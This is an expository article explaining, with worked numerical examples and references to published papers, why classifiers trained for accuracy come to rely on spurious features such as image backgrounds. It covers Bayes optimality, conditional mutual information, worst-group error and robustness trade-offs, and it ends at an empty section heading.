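# Why accuracy-maximising classifiers rely on spurious features

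## The question and the concepts it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. Developers usually build one by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the program's parameters until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Such a classifier tends to do well on new examples from the same source but can fail on examples from elsewhere. One common reason is that it depends on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that was correlated with the label in the training data but may not be later. Researchers have offered several explanations of why training for accuracy leads to this dependence. They seem to disagree partly because they use "optimal" in different senses, so the definitions need care.

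The standard illustration uses two classes, cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show grass behind the animal, and most photographs of camels show sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a neural network trains on such pictures and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it reduced its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The thought experiment is based on a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where a commercial image tagger missed cows on beaches, though that paper's own dataset came from twenty camera traps that monitor wild animals. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a harder test, in which every cow stands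 on sand and every camel on grass.

Aubin and colleagues turned the story into a data model in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). It has two dials: the share $s$ of cows among the animals, and the share $p$ of animals that stand on their usual background. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, a thousand training pictures divide on average like this:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
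| Camel | 50 | 450 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 900 of these pictures right. On the swapped test it gets none right.

### Classifiers, losses and distributions

The label $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and $x$ is the picture. A **classifier** computes a score $h(x)$ and predicts "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The **training distribution** $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ gives the probability of each kind of labelled picture appearing in the training data, and the **test distribution** $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$ gives the same for the pictures the classifier is used on. Most learning theory assumes the two are equal. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners often make them equal by shuffling all the data before splitting off a test set, which hides the kind of change that would expose a spurious feature.

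**Accuracy** is the probability of a correct answer, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[\,y\,h(x) > 0\,]$, and error is one minus accuracy. Both depend on the distribution $P$. The same background rule has an accuracy of 90% on the training distribution and 0% on the swapped one.

The quantity inside the brackets, $y\,h(x)$, is the **margin**, the score for the correct label, which is positive when the answer is right. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which makes it a poor guide for adjusting parameters gradually, so training normally minimises a smoother quantity, usually the **log loss**, $\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-y h(x)})$. The log loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2. It never quite reaches zero, so training can still reduce it slightly by increasing margins even after every answer is right, and the explanations based on margins start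 from this fact.

**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a classifier. It selects, from a family of classifiers, the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\hat h = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(y_i h(x_i))$. This formula does not distinguish features of the animal in an image from features of the landscape.

The **Bayes-optimal classifier** has the lowest possible error on a given distribution. It predicts the label that is more probable given the whole input: $h_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \text{sign}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y = 1 \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)$. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, but experimenters set them in synthetic problems, which is one reason so much of the theory uses such problems.

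### Features and groups

An **invariant feature** $x_{\text{inv}}$ has the same relation to the label in training and in use, meaning that $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_{\text{inv}}) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x_{\text{inv}})$. In the cow example, the animal's shape is an invariant feature. A **spurious feature** $x_{\text{sp}}$ also correlates with the label in training, but $P(y \mid x_{\text{sp}})$ can change in use. Other papers call invariant features "core" or "stable" and spurious ones "shortcuts". Nagarajan and colleagues make the same division by first defining the classifier that does best in the worst case, then calling the features it uses invariant. Their definition also makes the animal's shape invariant.

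The background feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The **majority group** is the training examples with $y\,x_{\text{sp}} > 0$, the 900 animals on their usual background, and the **minority group** is those with $y\,x_{\text{sp}} < 0$, the other 100. Keeping all four cells of the table separate is often useful. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) does this and uses the **worst-group error**, which is the error rate in the cell $g$ where the classifier does worst, $\max_g \Pr[\,y\,h(x) < 0 \mid g\,]$. The background rule has a worst-group error of 100% and an average error of 10%.

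Gaps of this sort also occur outside toy examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An image network (ResNet50) trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy, on these two datasets among others.

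A classifier can score low on a small group, such as waterbirds on land, without relying on the background. The group may be harder for other reasons, or the training data may contain too few examples of it. Synthetic data removes some of the uncertainty about the cause, because the experimenter can make the groups differ only in the spurious feature.

### Fully predictive and fully informative

An invariant feature is **fully predictive** if it determines the label without error, so that $y = d(x_{\text{inv}})$ for some function $d$. For example, the animal's shape is fully predictive in sharp, correctly labelled photographs of cows and camels, because a person can tell the two apart by shape alone.

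The feature is **fully informative** if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the feature is known: $y \perp x \mid x_{\text{inv}}$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Even a fully informative feature may not predict the label perfectly. Suppose a clerk flips one label in ten at random, regardless of the picture. Shape now predicts the recorded label only 90% of the time. The background predicts it 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$) but gives no information about which labels were flipped, so a picture with a cow's shape has a 90% chance of the label "cow" whether the background is grass or sand. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) builds its main model of classification on noise of this kind, which flips the label with a fixed probability below one half,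 independently of both features.

So every fully predictive feature is fully informative, but not every fully informative feature is fully predictive. If the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the invariant feature provides, the invariant feature is only **partly informative**. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of blurred photographs, where the people labelling them may rely on the background. They think such cases are rare and that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features.

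The literature does not use these terms consistently. Nagarajan and colleagues use "perfectly informative" and "fully predictive" for the same property, and *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "perfect stable feature". All three phrases mean fully predictive in the sense above. Real benchmarks fit the definition less neatly. Puli and colleagues treat Waterbirds as a task in which the bird's body determines the label, but the 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets also tests on a version with corrected labels, so the original labels contain mistakes. If those mistakes are unrelated to the background, the bird's body is still fully informative but no longer fully predictive.

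### Optimal in training, optimal in the worst case, and learned

"The best classifier" can mean the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, the one with the lowest worst-case error across test distributions, or, more loosely, whatever a good training algorithm returns. These can be three different classifiers.

If the photographs in the earlier table of a thousand animals are so blurred that shape identifies the right animal only 85% of the time, and these errors are unrelated to the background, then the background is right more often when the two disagree. The Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution therefore follows the background and scores 90%, while a rule that follows shape would score 85%. On the swapped test, the background rule scores 0% and the shape rule still scores 85%.

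Which rule is best in the worst case depends on which test distributions are possible. With no restriction, as Ahuja and colleagues observe, no classifier is better than another, because for each one there is a distribution that labels every input the opposite way and gives it an error of 100%. The usual restriction fixes the relation between shape and label and lets the backgrounds vary. If $\mathbb{D}$ is the set of distributions that remain, the worst-case optimum is $h^* = \arg\min_h \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} \text{error}_D(h)$. In the blurred example this is the shape rule, which achieves 85% accuracy whatever the backgrounds are. No classifier can beat 85% when half the animals of each kind stand on each background, because the background then gives no information about the label.

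Worst-group error is a special case of the same idea. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues take the possible test distributions to be all mixtures of the groups in the training data. A classifier's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its errors on the groups. This average cannot exceed the largest group error, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error.

If the photographs are instead sharp, so that shape fully predicts the label, the two optima no longer conflict, because the shape rule makes no errors in training or on any permitted test distribution. Puli and colleagues write this as $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_{\text{inv}}) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. If a trained classifier still fails when the backgrounds change, the cause cannot be the optimum that training targets.

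The reliance on spurious features can come from which classifier training finds. Many classifiers can have the same low training error, as a two-dimensional example from Ahuja and colleagues shows. Let the score be $h(x) = w_{\text{inv}} x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} x_{\text{sp}}$, with both features equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and $y = x_{\text{inv}}$. Every choice of weights with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{sp}}|$ classifies all four groups correctly. Now suppose $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.5$, and a camel ($x_{\text{inv}} = -1$) appears in front of a far greener field than any in training, with $x_{\text{sp}} = 3$. Its score is $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, so the classifier calls it a cow. Only $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$ prevents errors under every such change, but it has the same training error as the other choices. The training algorithm and chance variation in the finite sample therefore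 determine which of the error-free classifiers is chosen.

Training can produce a classifier that relies on a spurious feature even when a perfect rule is available. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 synthetic examples in which one input coordinate equalled the label and another agreed with it 90% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on a test distribution where the second coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

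Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measure the gap between the optimal and the learned classifier. They score how far a classifier's decisions follow the spurious feature rather than the invariant one, then subtract the Bayes-optimal classifier's score from the model's: $\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$. A model that relies on the background exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal classifier does has a bias of zero, even if it would fail the swapped test completely.

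### The two older explanations, and an objection

Nagarajan and colleagues sort earlier theoretical accounts into two families. In one, both the invariant and the spurious feature predict the label only partly, and the classifier that maximises accuracy cannot afford to ignore either. The blurred photographs above are an instance. (Strictly, the invariant feature must be partly informative; the clerk's random slips also make prediction imperfect, but no background can repair them.)

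The other family of explanations is based on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simpler functions of the input first, or only those. In these explanations, both features typically predict the label perfectly, but the spurious one is easier to learn. For instance, a straight boundary can separate the classes along the spurious feature, while the invariant feature requires a more complicated boundary.

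Nagarajan and colleagues call both accounts useful but incomplete, because classifiers also rely on spurious features in tasks where the invariant feature is fully predictive, a simple linear boundary suffices to use it, and the spurious feature is not fully predictive. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed each image through a random transformation with enough output dimensions to make the classes linearly separable, and appended one number, positive or negative, to represent the background colour. This number agreed with the class more often than not in training and always disagreed in testing. They then fitted the max-margin classifier, which is the separating classifier with the smallest weight norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its test accuracy fell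 steadily as the training correlation between the number and the class rose from none to perfect. Neither account applies over most of that range.

The objection raises a puzzle, which Nagarajan and colleagues point out themselves. Suppose the task is reduced to four points, cows and camels each on grass and on sand, with shape fully predictive of the label. The max-margin classifier then puts no weight on the background, however strongly background and label are correlated, as long as some minority examples remain. So the simplest version of the example meant to illustrate the failure doesn't produce it. An explanation of why classifiers fail on such easy tasks has to identify what the four points leave out, whether in the data or in the way training proceeds.

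## When the most accurate classifier must use the spurious feature

Shape determines the label at each of the four points, so the background adds no information. In blurred photographs, shape leaves some doubt about the animal, and the background may reduce it. If it does, the best possible classifier for the training distribution uses the background, however much data its developers collect. Whether the background helps depends on a condition that follows from the definitions of the loss and of accuracy.

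### What the background has to add

Write $C$ for the invariant feature, $S$ for the spurious feature and $Y$ for the label, all distributed as in training. Training with the log loss amounts to predicting probabilities. A score $h$ corresponds to a probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-h})$ for the label $+1$, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. For a classifier that can use both features, the average loss has two parts:

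$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y \mid C,S)] = H(Y \mid C,S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid C,S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid C,S)\big)\big].$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C,S)$ measures how uncertain the label remains once both features are known. The other term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H(Y \mid C,S)$, and a classifier reaches it by predicting the true probabilities.

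By the same argument, a classifier that sees only $C$ cannot get below $H(Y \mid C)$. The value of the spurious feature is the difference:

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C,S) = I(Y;S \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid C,S)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid C)\big)\big].$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the label and $S$ given $C$. Because it is an average of divergences, it is zero only if $P(Y \mid C,S) = P(Y \mid C)$ for every combination of features that occurs, which is what $Y \perp S \mid C$ means. So the log-loss optimum uses the spurious feature exactly when $S$ and $Y$ are dependent given $C$, that is, when the invariant feature is only partly informative in the sense defined earlier.

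This result is standard, and recent papers use it for other purposes. *CCMP* (2025), on selecting features from high-dimensional data, relies on the fact that the label is conditionally independent of the remaining features, given a subset, exactly when the label probabilities depend only on that subset. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same unavoidable extra error for a missing variable. Under cross-entropy, another name for the log loss, this error is the conditional mutual information between the label and the missing variable, given the features in use.

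Accuracy sets a stricter condition. A classifier that sees only shape must give one answer to all pictures with the same shape. Adding the background helps only if it changes that answer for some of them. Let $F$ be the set of combinations $(c,s)$ for which the more probable label given both features differs from the more probable label given $c$ alone. The gain in accuracy is then

$$\sum_{(c,s)\in F} P(c,s)\,\big|\,2P(Y=1 \mid c,s) - 1\,\big|.$$

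Suppose a blurred outline makes "cow" 90% probable, and the background changes this to 97% on grass and 60% on sand. The best answer is "cow" on either background, so using the background doesn't improve accuracy. But ordinary training minimises log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. The classifier that minimises log loss therefore uses the background whenever it changes the probability of the label given the outline, even if the answer stays the same.

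### Features that make independent mistakes

The simplest case in which the condition holds is one where $C$ and $S$ are independent given the label. Once the animal is known to be a cow, the blur on its outline then has nothing to do with the ground it stands on. Bayes' rule lets the probabilities of the two features multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid c,s) = \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid c) + \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid s) - \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1),$$

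where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves this as part of a theorem on reusing unstable features in new surroundings. The last term prevents double counting when one class is more common. For example, if 80% of the animals are cows, and shape and background each put the probability of "cow" at 90%, the correct combined figure is 95.3%. Without the subtraction it would be 98.8%.

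The equation gives the usual argument for why classifiers rely on $S$. When the features' errors are independent and $S$ correlates with the label at all, $S$ shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the shape. This shift is irrelevant only where shape already makes the label certain and the log-odds are infinite. The classifier that minimises log-loss therefore uses $S$ whenever $C$ leaves any doubt about the label.

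Suppose the classes are equally common, shape identifies the right animal 75% of the time and the background 85% of the time. The log-odds are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for shape and $\ln(17/3) \approx 1.73$ for the background. When they agree, the sum is 2.83, a probability of 94%. When they differ, the background wins by 0.64, which gives its label a probability of 65%. The accuracy maximiser therefore follows the background in every picture and ignores shape, although shape is informative too. Exchanging the two rates reverses the roles:

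| | Shape 75%, background 85% | Shape 85%, background 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when the features agree | 94% | 94% |
| Confidence when they differ | 65%, for the background's label | 65%, for shape's label |
| Best accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Log loss saved by using the background | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy if the background's link reverses | 15% | 85% |

In the right-hand column, a classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy, but the classifier that minimises log-loss still uses it. If a classifier used only shape, its confidence would be 85% in every picture. The log-loss optimum's confidence is 94% when the background agrees with the shape and 65% when it doesn't, which lowers the average loss from 0.42 to 0.35.

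If the background's link to the label reverses, so that the background is right only 25% of the time, accuracy remains 85% because the sign of the score always follows shape. But the log loss rises to 0.65, well above the 0.42 that shape alone would have given and close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always reports 50%. Anyone who acts only on the classifier's confident predictions would find more of them wrong, which measuring overall accuracy would not reveal.

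An experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* comes close to the left-hand column. The input consisted of two binary features that erred independently given the label. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in the other, an average of 82.5% if the two sets count equally, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A small network trained by ERM scored 9.9% on the test data, almost exactly what using only the unstable feature would score. Invariant risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues' training method, scored 74.9%, almost exactly what using only the stable feature would score. Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, has the same structure as this experiment.

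Both networks received the features directly as numbers, so difficulty in extracting shape from pixels cannot explain the failure. The unstable feature was still useful in the test. It was right 10% of the time, so reversing its meaning would make it right 90% of the time. The paper's method relearned the feature's meaning from unlabelled test examples and reached 89.2% accuracy. The ERM classifier failed because it kept using the relation it had learned in training.

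### Features that vary continuously

Binary features force an all-or-nothing choice on the accuracy maximiser. With continuous features it can give each one some weight. Let the pair $x = (C,S)$ have a normal (Gaussian) distribution around the mean $\mu = (\mu_C,\mu_S)$ for cows and around $-\mu$ for camels, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, and let the classes be equally common. The log-odds are the difference between two quadratic expressions. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

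$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \tfrac12(x+\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x+\mu) = 2\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x.$$

The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the inverse covariance times the means. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

If shape $C$ and the spurious feature $S$ are independent, with means $\pm1$ and variance 1, either alone gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. The most accurate classifier weights them equally, predicting the sign of $C + S$, and reaches $\Phi(\sqrt2) = 92.1\%$. If the relation between $S$ and the label reverses after training, $C + S$ has mean zero for both animals and accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used shape alone would still be at 84.1%, which is 8 points lower than the combined classifier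 before the change and 34 points higher after it.

When the features have unequal variances, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. Nagarajan and colleagues use such a case to illustrate reliance on the background. Their printed formula mistakenly divides by the standard deviation, but this doesn't change their qualitative conclusion. They point out that the reliance fades as the noise in the invariant feature goes to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for shape and 1 for the background, the weights are 4 to 1. The optimal classifier is 98.7% accurate in training, and reversing the background's correlation with the label lowers this to 91.0%. Shape alone would give 97.7% in both settings. Less noise in shape reduces both the gain from using the background and the loss when the background changes.

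*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses the same Gaussian model group by group. The best weights on $(S,C)$ are proportional to $(\mu_S,\mu_C)$ where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and to $(-\mu_S,\mu_C)$ where it disagrees, so no single set of weights is best for both groups. In a pooled training set, the larger group determines the sign of the weight on $S$. The size of that weight is easiest to compute when $S$ is binary.

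### The cost to the minority group

As before, let shape $C$ be Gaussian with means $\pm1$ and variance 1. Let the background $S$ be grass ($+1$) or sand ($-1$), matching the animal 90% of the time independently of the blur. The log-odds of a cow are $2C + S\ln 9$, so the most accurate classifier labels an animal on grass a cow if $C > -1.10$, and an animal on sand a cow only if $C > 1.10$. Identifying an animal on its less usual background therefore takes stronger evidence from shape.

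A cow on grass passes with probability $\Phi(2.10) = 98.2\%$. A cow on sand passes with probability $\Phi(-0.10) = 46.1\%$, because the typical cow has $C = 1$, just below the threshold. Camels have the same rates by symmetry. The most accurate classifier therefore has an overall accuracy of $0.9 \times 98.2\% + 0.1 \times 46.1\% = 93.0\%$, better than shape alone (84.1%) or the background alone (90%), but its accuracy on the minority group is slightly below chance.

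Changing the reliability of either feature changes the gap:

| Shape alone | Background alone | Best overall | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 70% | 86.1% | 92.3% | 71.8% |
| 84.1% | 90% | 93.0% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| 84.1% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.95% | 9.7% |
| 97.7% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 92.7% |

These figures do not come from a flaw in training, because the classifier uses the exact probabilities, has no limit on its data, and has no preference for simple features. A high worst-group error on a real dataset is therefore not enough to show that the training algorithm failed to find the optimum, since the optimum itself may have a high worst-group error. The size of the effect also depends on how clearly the pictures show shape. In the last row, where the backgrounds are the same as in the second row but the pictures are sharper, the minority group's accuracy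 is only five points lower than with a classifier that uses shape alone.

Sagawa and colleagues use distributions of this sort in their simulations, which likewise put 90% of the examples in the majority and add noise to both kinds of feature. But they mainly study how model size affects the result.

### Many weak features

Several spurious features can together outweigh shape, even if each is weaker than shape alone. Suppose shape is right 85% of the time, and the colour of the ground and the colour of the sky are each right 75% of the time, all independently given the animal. When both colours contradict shape, their log-odds add up to 2.20 against shape's 1.73, so the most accurate classifier follows the colours. Its accuracy is 88.1%, compared with 85% for shape alone or shape with only one of the colours.

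*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of this. The paper is about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In its model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

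With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label 51.2% of the time, so it looks unimportant on its own. Averaging all the weak features keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt d = 100$, to 0.01. The sign of the average therefore matches the label with probability $\Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$. More generally, the average's accuracy exceeds 99% whenever $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt d$.

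The most accurate classifier sums the log-odds of all the features, giving $x_1 \ln 19 + 2\eta\sum_i x_i$. The strong feature contributes $\pm2.94$. Together, the weak features contribute 18 in the direction of the label on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so the strong feature affects the answer only in the rare cases where the weak features nearly cancel out. Comparing the features' individual accuracies, 95% against 51.2%, would wrongly suggest that the strong feature matters more.

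An adversary who can change every number in the input by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. This change is small compared with the noise in any one feature, but it reverses the correlation of every weak feature with the label, and the optimal classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under this attack. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

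The bound holds because some attacked inputs look exactly like natural inputs with the opposite label, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Inputs with $x_1 = +1$ whose weak features are distributed as they are for the label $-1$ can arise in two ways. Some are natural examples labelled $-1$ in which the strong feature is wrong, a fraction $1-p$ of that class. Others arise when an adversary attacks examples labelled $+1$ in which the strong feature is right, a fraction $p$ of that class.

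If the classifier answers $+1$ on a share $u$ of these inputs, it adds $(1-p)u$ to its natural error and $pu$ to its accuracy under attack, a gain of $p/(1-p)$ per unit of natural error. On inputs where $x_1$ is also $-1$, the gain is only $(1-p)/p$ per unit. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times the natural error. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this bound, with 95% accuracy both with and without the attack.

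Unlike the background in the cow example, the weak features keep their relation to the label in all ordinary use, and only an adversary breaks it. The attack is still a change of distribution in which the useful but unreliable features reverse, and the trade-off has the same source as in the Gaussian example with two features. The trade-off also depends on $p$ being below 1. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor $p/(1-p)$ grows without limit and the theorem no longer rules anything out. This matches the general condition, since the weak features add no information when a strong feature determines the label.

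### Noisy shape without any reliance

In all of these examples, the invariant feature predicts the label only partly, and the optimal classifier uses the spurious one. But a partly predictive invariant feature does not always force the optimal classifier to rely on a spurious one, although the summary of earlier work by Nagarajan and colleagues can be read as implying that it does. The examples also assumed that the features make independent mistakes. Without this assumption, $S$ can correlate strongly with the label and still add nothing to the prediction.

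The clerk's random labelling slips, described earlier, provide a counterexample. Adding the log-odds of shape and background would give a cow on grass a 97.6% chance of the label "cow", but the true figure is 90%. The addition fails because the two features' errors are not independent, since a single slip by the clerk makes both features wrong. Here $I(Y;S \mid C) = 0$, and the optimal classifier ignores the background under either loss.

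Gaussian features provide a counterexample with no label noise in the ordinary sense. Hermann and colleagues build their synthetic data from two Gaussian features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.6 within each class. They make the invariant feature 90% accurate on its own, which requires a mean of $\mu_C = \Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. For a correlation $\rho$, multiplying out $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ gives weights proportional to

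$$w_C \propto \mu_C - \rho\mu_S, \qquad w_S \propto \mu_S - \rho\mu_C.$$

The weight on the spurious feature is zero when $\mu_S = 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.77$, which makes $S$ alone 77.9% accurate. At that point $S$ equals $0.6\,C$ plus noise that is independent of both $C$ and the label. It is a blurred copy of the invariant feature, and someone who already has the original learns nothing from the copy. Moving away from that point in either direction restores the reliance:

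| Accuracy of $S$ alone | Weight on $S$ relative to $C$ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.25 | 90.6% |
| 77.9% | 0 | 90.0% |
| 85% | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 92.4% |

The weight in the first row is negative because the two features share some noise, as they might if dim light distorted the measurements of both the animal and the ground. A spurious feature with little signal of its own mainly measures this shared noise, so subtracting it removes noise from the invariant feature. If the background's link to the label then reverses while the noise stays the same, accuracy rises to 94.8%. Using a spurious feature makes accuracy depend on how that feature behaves, but changes in its behaviour don't always reduce accuracy.

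Hermann and colleagues remark that some reliance on the shortcut is Bayes-optimal when the two features are correlated. This is true at most settings in their experiments but not at 77.9%, which is within the range they study. $S$ would also be useful without correlation within the classes, since its weight at $\rho = 0$ would be proportional to $\mu_S$, and positive correlation reduces that weight. These problems with the remark do not affect their measure of bias, which subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut at each setting.

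A feature can also be useful without correlating with the label. If $C$ and $S$ are independent coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product, then neither predicts the label better than chance, but together they determine it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* mentions a label of this kind as a case where separately trained predictions cannot be combined. Such an $S$ falls outside the usual definition of a spurious feature, which requires a correlation. The example still shows that the correlation between background and label, which people usually report for a dataset, is a poor guide to whether the most accurate classifier must use the background. That depends on how much the label still varies with the background among pictures with the same shape.

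### What more data cannot change

More examples from the same distribution bring a flexible classifier closer to $P(Y \mid C,S)$. If this differs from $P(Y \mid C)$, the extra examples make the classifier's use of the background more precise but don't reduce it. In the example with Gaussian shape and a 90% background, the weight on the background settles at $\ln 9$ whether the training set has a million pictures or a billion. Tsipras and colleagues likewise call their trade-off a property of the distribution and "not due to having insufficient samples".

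Their experiments on images are consistent with this. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to be as misleading as possible, raised accuracy on ordinary images when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate on ordinary images than the standard ones. One would expect this if the standard models were learning to use features that the adversarially trained models had to give up. But nobody knows the optimal classifier for these images, so the results are not proof that this is the cause.

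Developers can't remove the reliance just by collecting more of the same data. Sharper photographs reduce how much the background can add to accuracy. Collecting equal numbers of each animal on each background makes $S$ independent of the label, and if the features also err independently, the most accurate classifier gives $S$ no weight. In the Gaussian example, this classifier would be 84.1% accurate on every group, below the 93.0% available on the original mixture. Developers can also change the objective. In the model with many weak features, Tsipras and colleagues show that a linear classifier trained on a standard margin-based loss has over 99% accuracy on normal inputs but less than 1% on attacked ones, while minimising the same loss on attacked inputs yields an accuracy of $p$ on both.

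In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) directly compared using more data with using different data. Their models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a numerical problem from 59 measurements of the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order changes 23 of the 59 measurements but not the correct prediction. They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

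A model that used all 59 measurements scored 0.85 on ordinary problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model that used only the 36 unaffected measurements scored 0.45 on both. Doubling the training set with new ordinary problems left the score on stretched problems at 0.27 or below. Adding stretched copies of the training problems raised that score to at least 0.53 but lowered the score on ordinary problems, which fell from 0.85 to 0.75 for this pair of algorithms.

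A partly informative invariant feature would produce this pattern, including the loss of ordinary accuracy. However, all the problems came from 24 functions that appeared in both training and testing. When the authors allowed for a different choice of functions, it was no longer clear that the restricted model did better on stretched problems.

Tanaka and colleagues also build the condition derived above into their definition of shortcut learning. They call a feature spurious if it depends on the target given the core features during training, and is independent of the target given the core features during deployment. Shortcut learning then means that a predictor relies on such a feature. The second half of the definition gives them a short proof that reliance does harm. Let $\bar h(C)$ be the predictor's average output over the spurious feature for a given value of the core feature. The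 squared error in deployment splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-Y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2],$$

and the last term, the variation in output that the spurious feature causes, is pure loss.

The cow example meets this definition if the pictures are blurred in training and the backgrounds are random in use. The optimal classifier from before, trained with Gaussian shape and a background that matches the animal 90% of the time, then scores 72.1%, the mean of its two group accuracies. Shape alone scores 84.1%. The example doesn't meet the definition on the swapped test, because a reversed background still carries information about the animal, and a classifier that knew of the reversal could use the background to improve its accuracy.

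The definition has a more serious consequence for sharp pictures, where shape determines the label. The background then cannot depend on the label given the shape, so the definition does not count it as a spurious feature. Yet the linear classifier that Puli and colleagues trained relied on a redundant feature of this kind, and its accuracy fell below 40% when the correlation changed. Because the definition requires conditional dependence in training, it covers the cases in which the best classifier uses the background, but not this failure. How much of the reliance seen in practice it covers depends on how often real invariant features are only partly informative about the label.

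## What makes an invariant feature only partly informative

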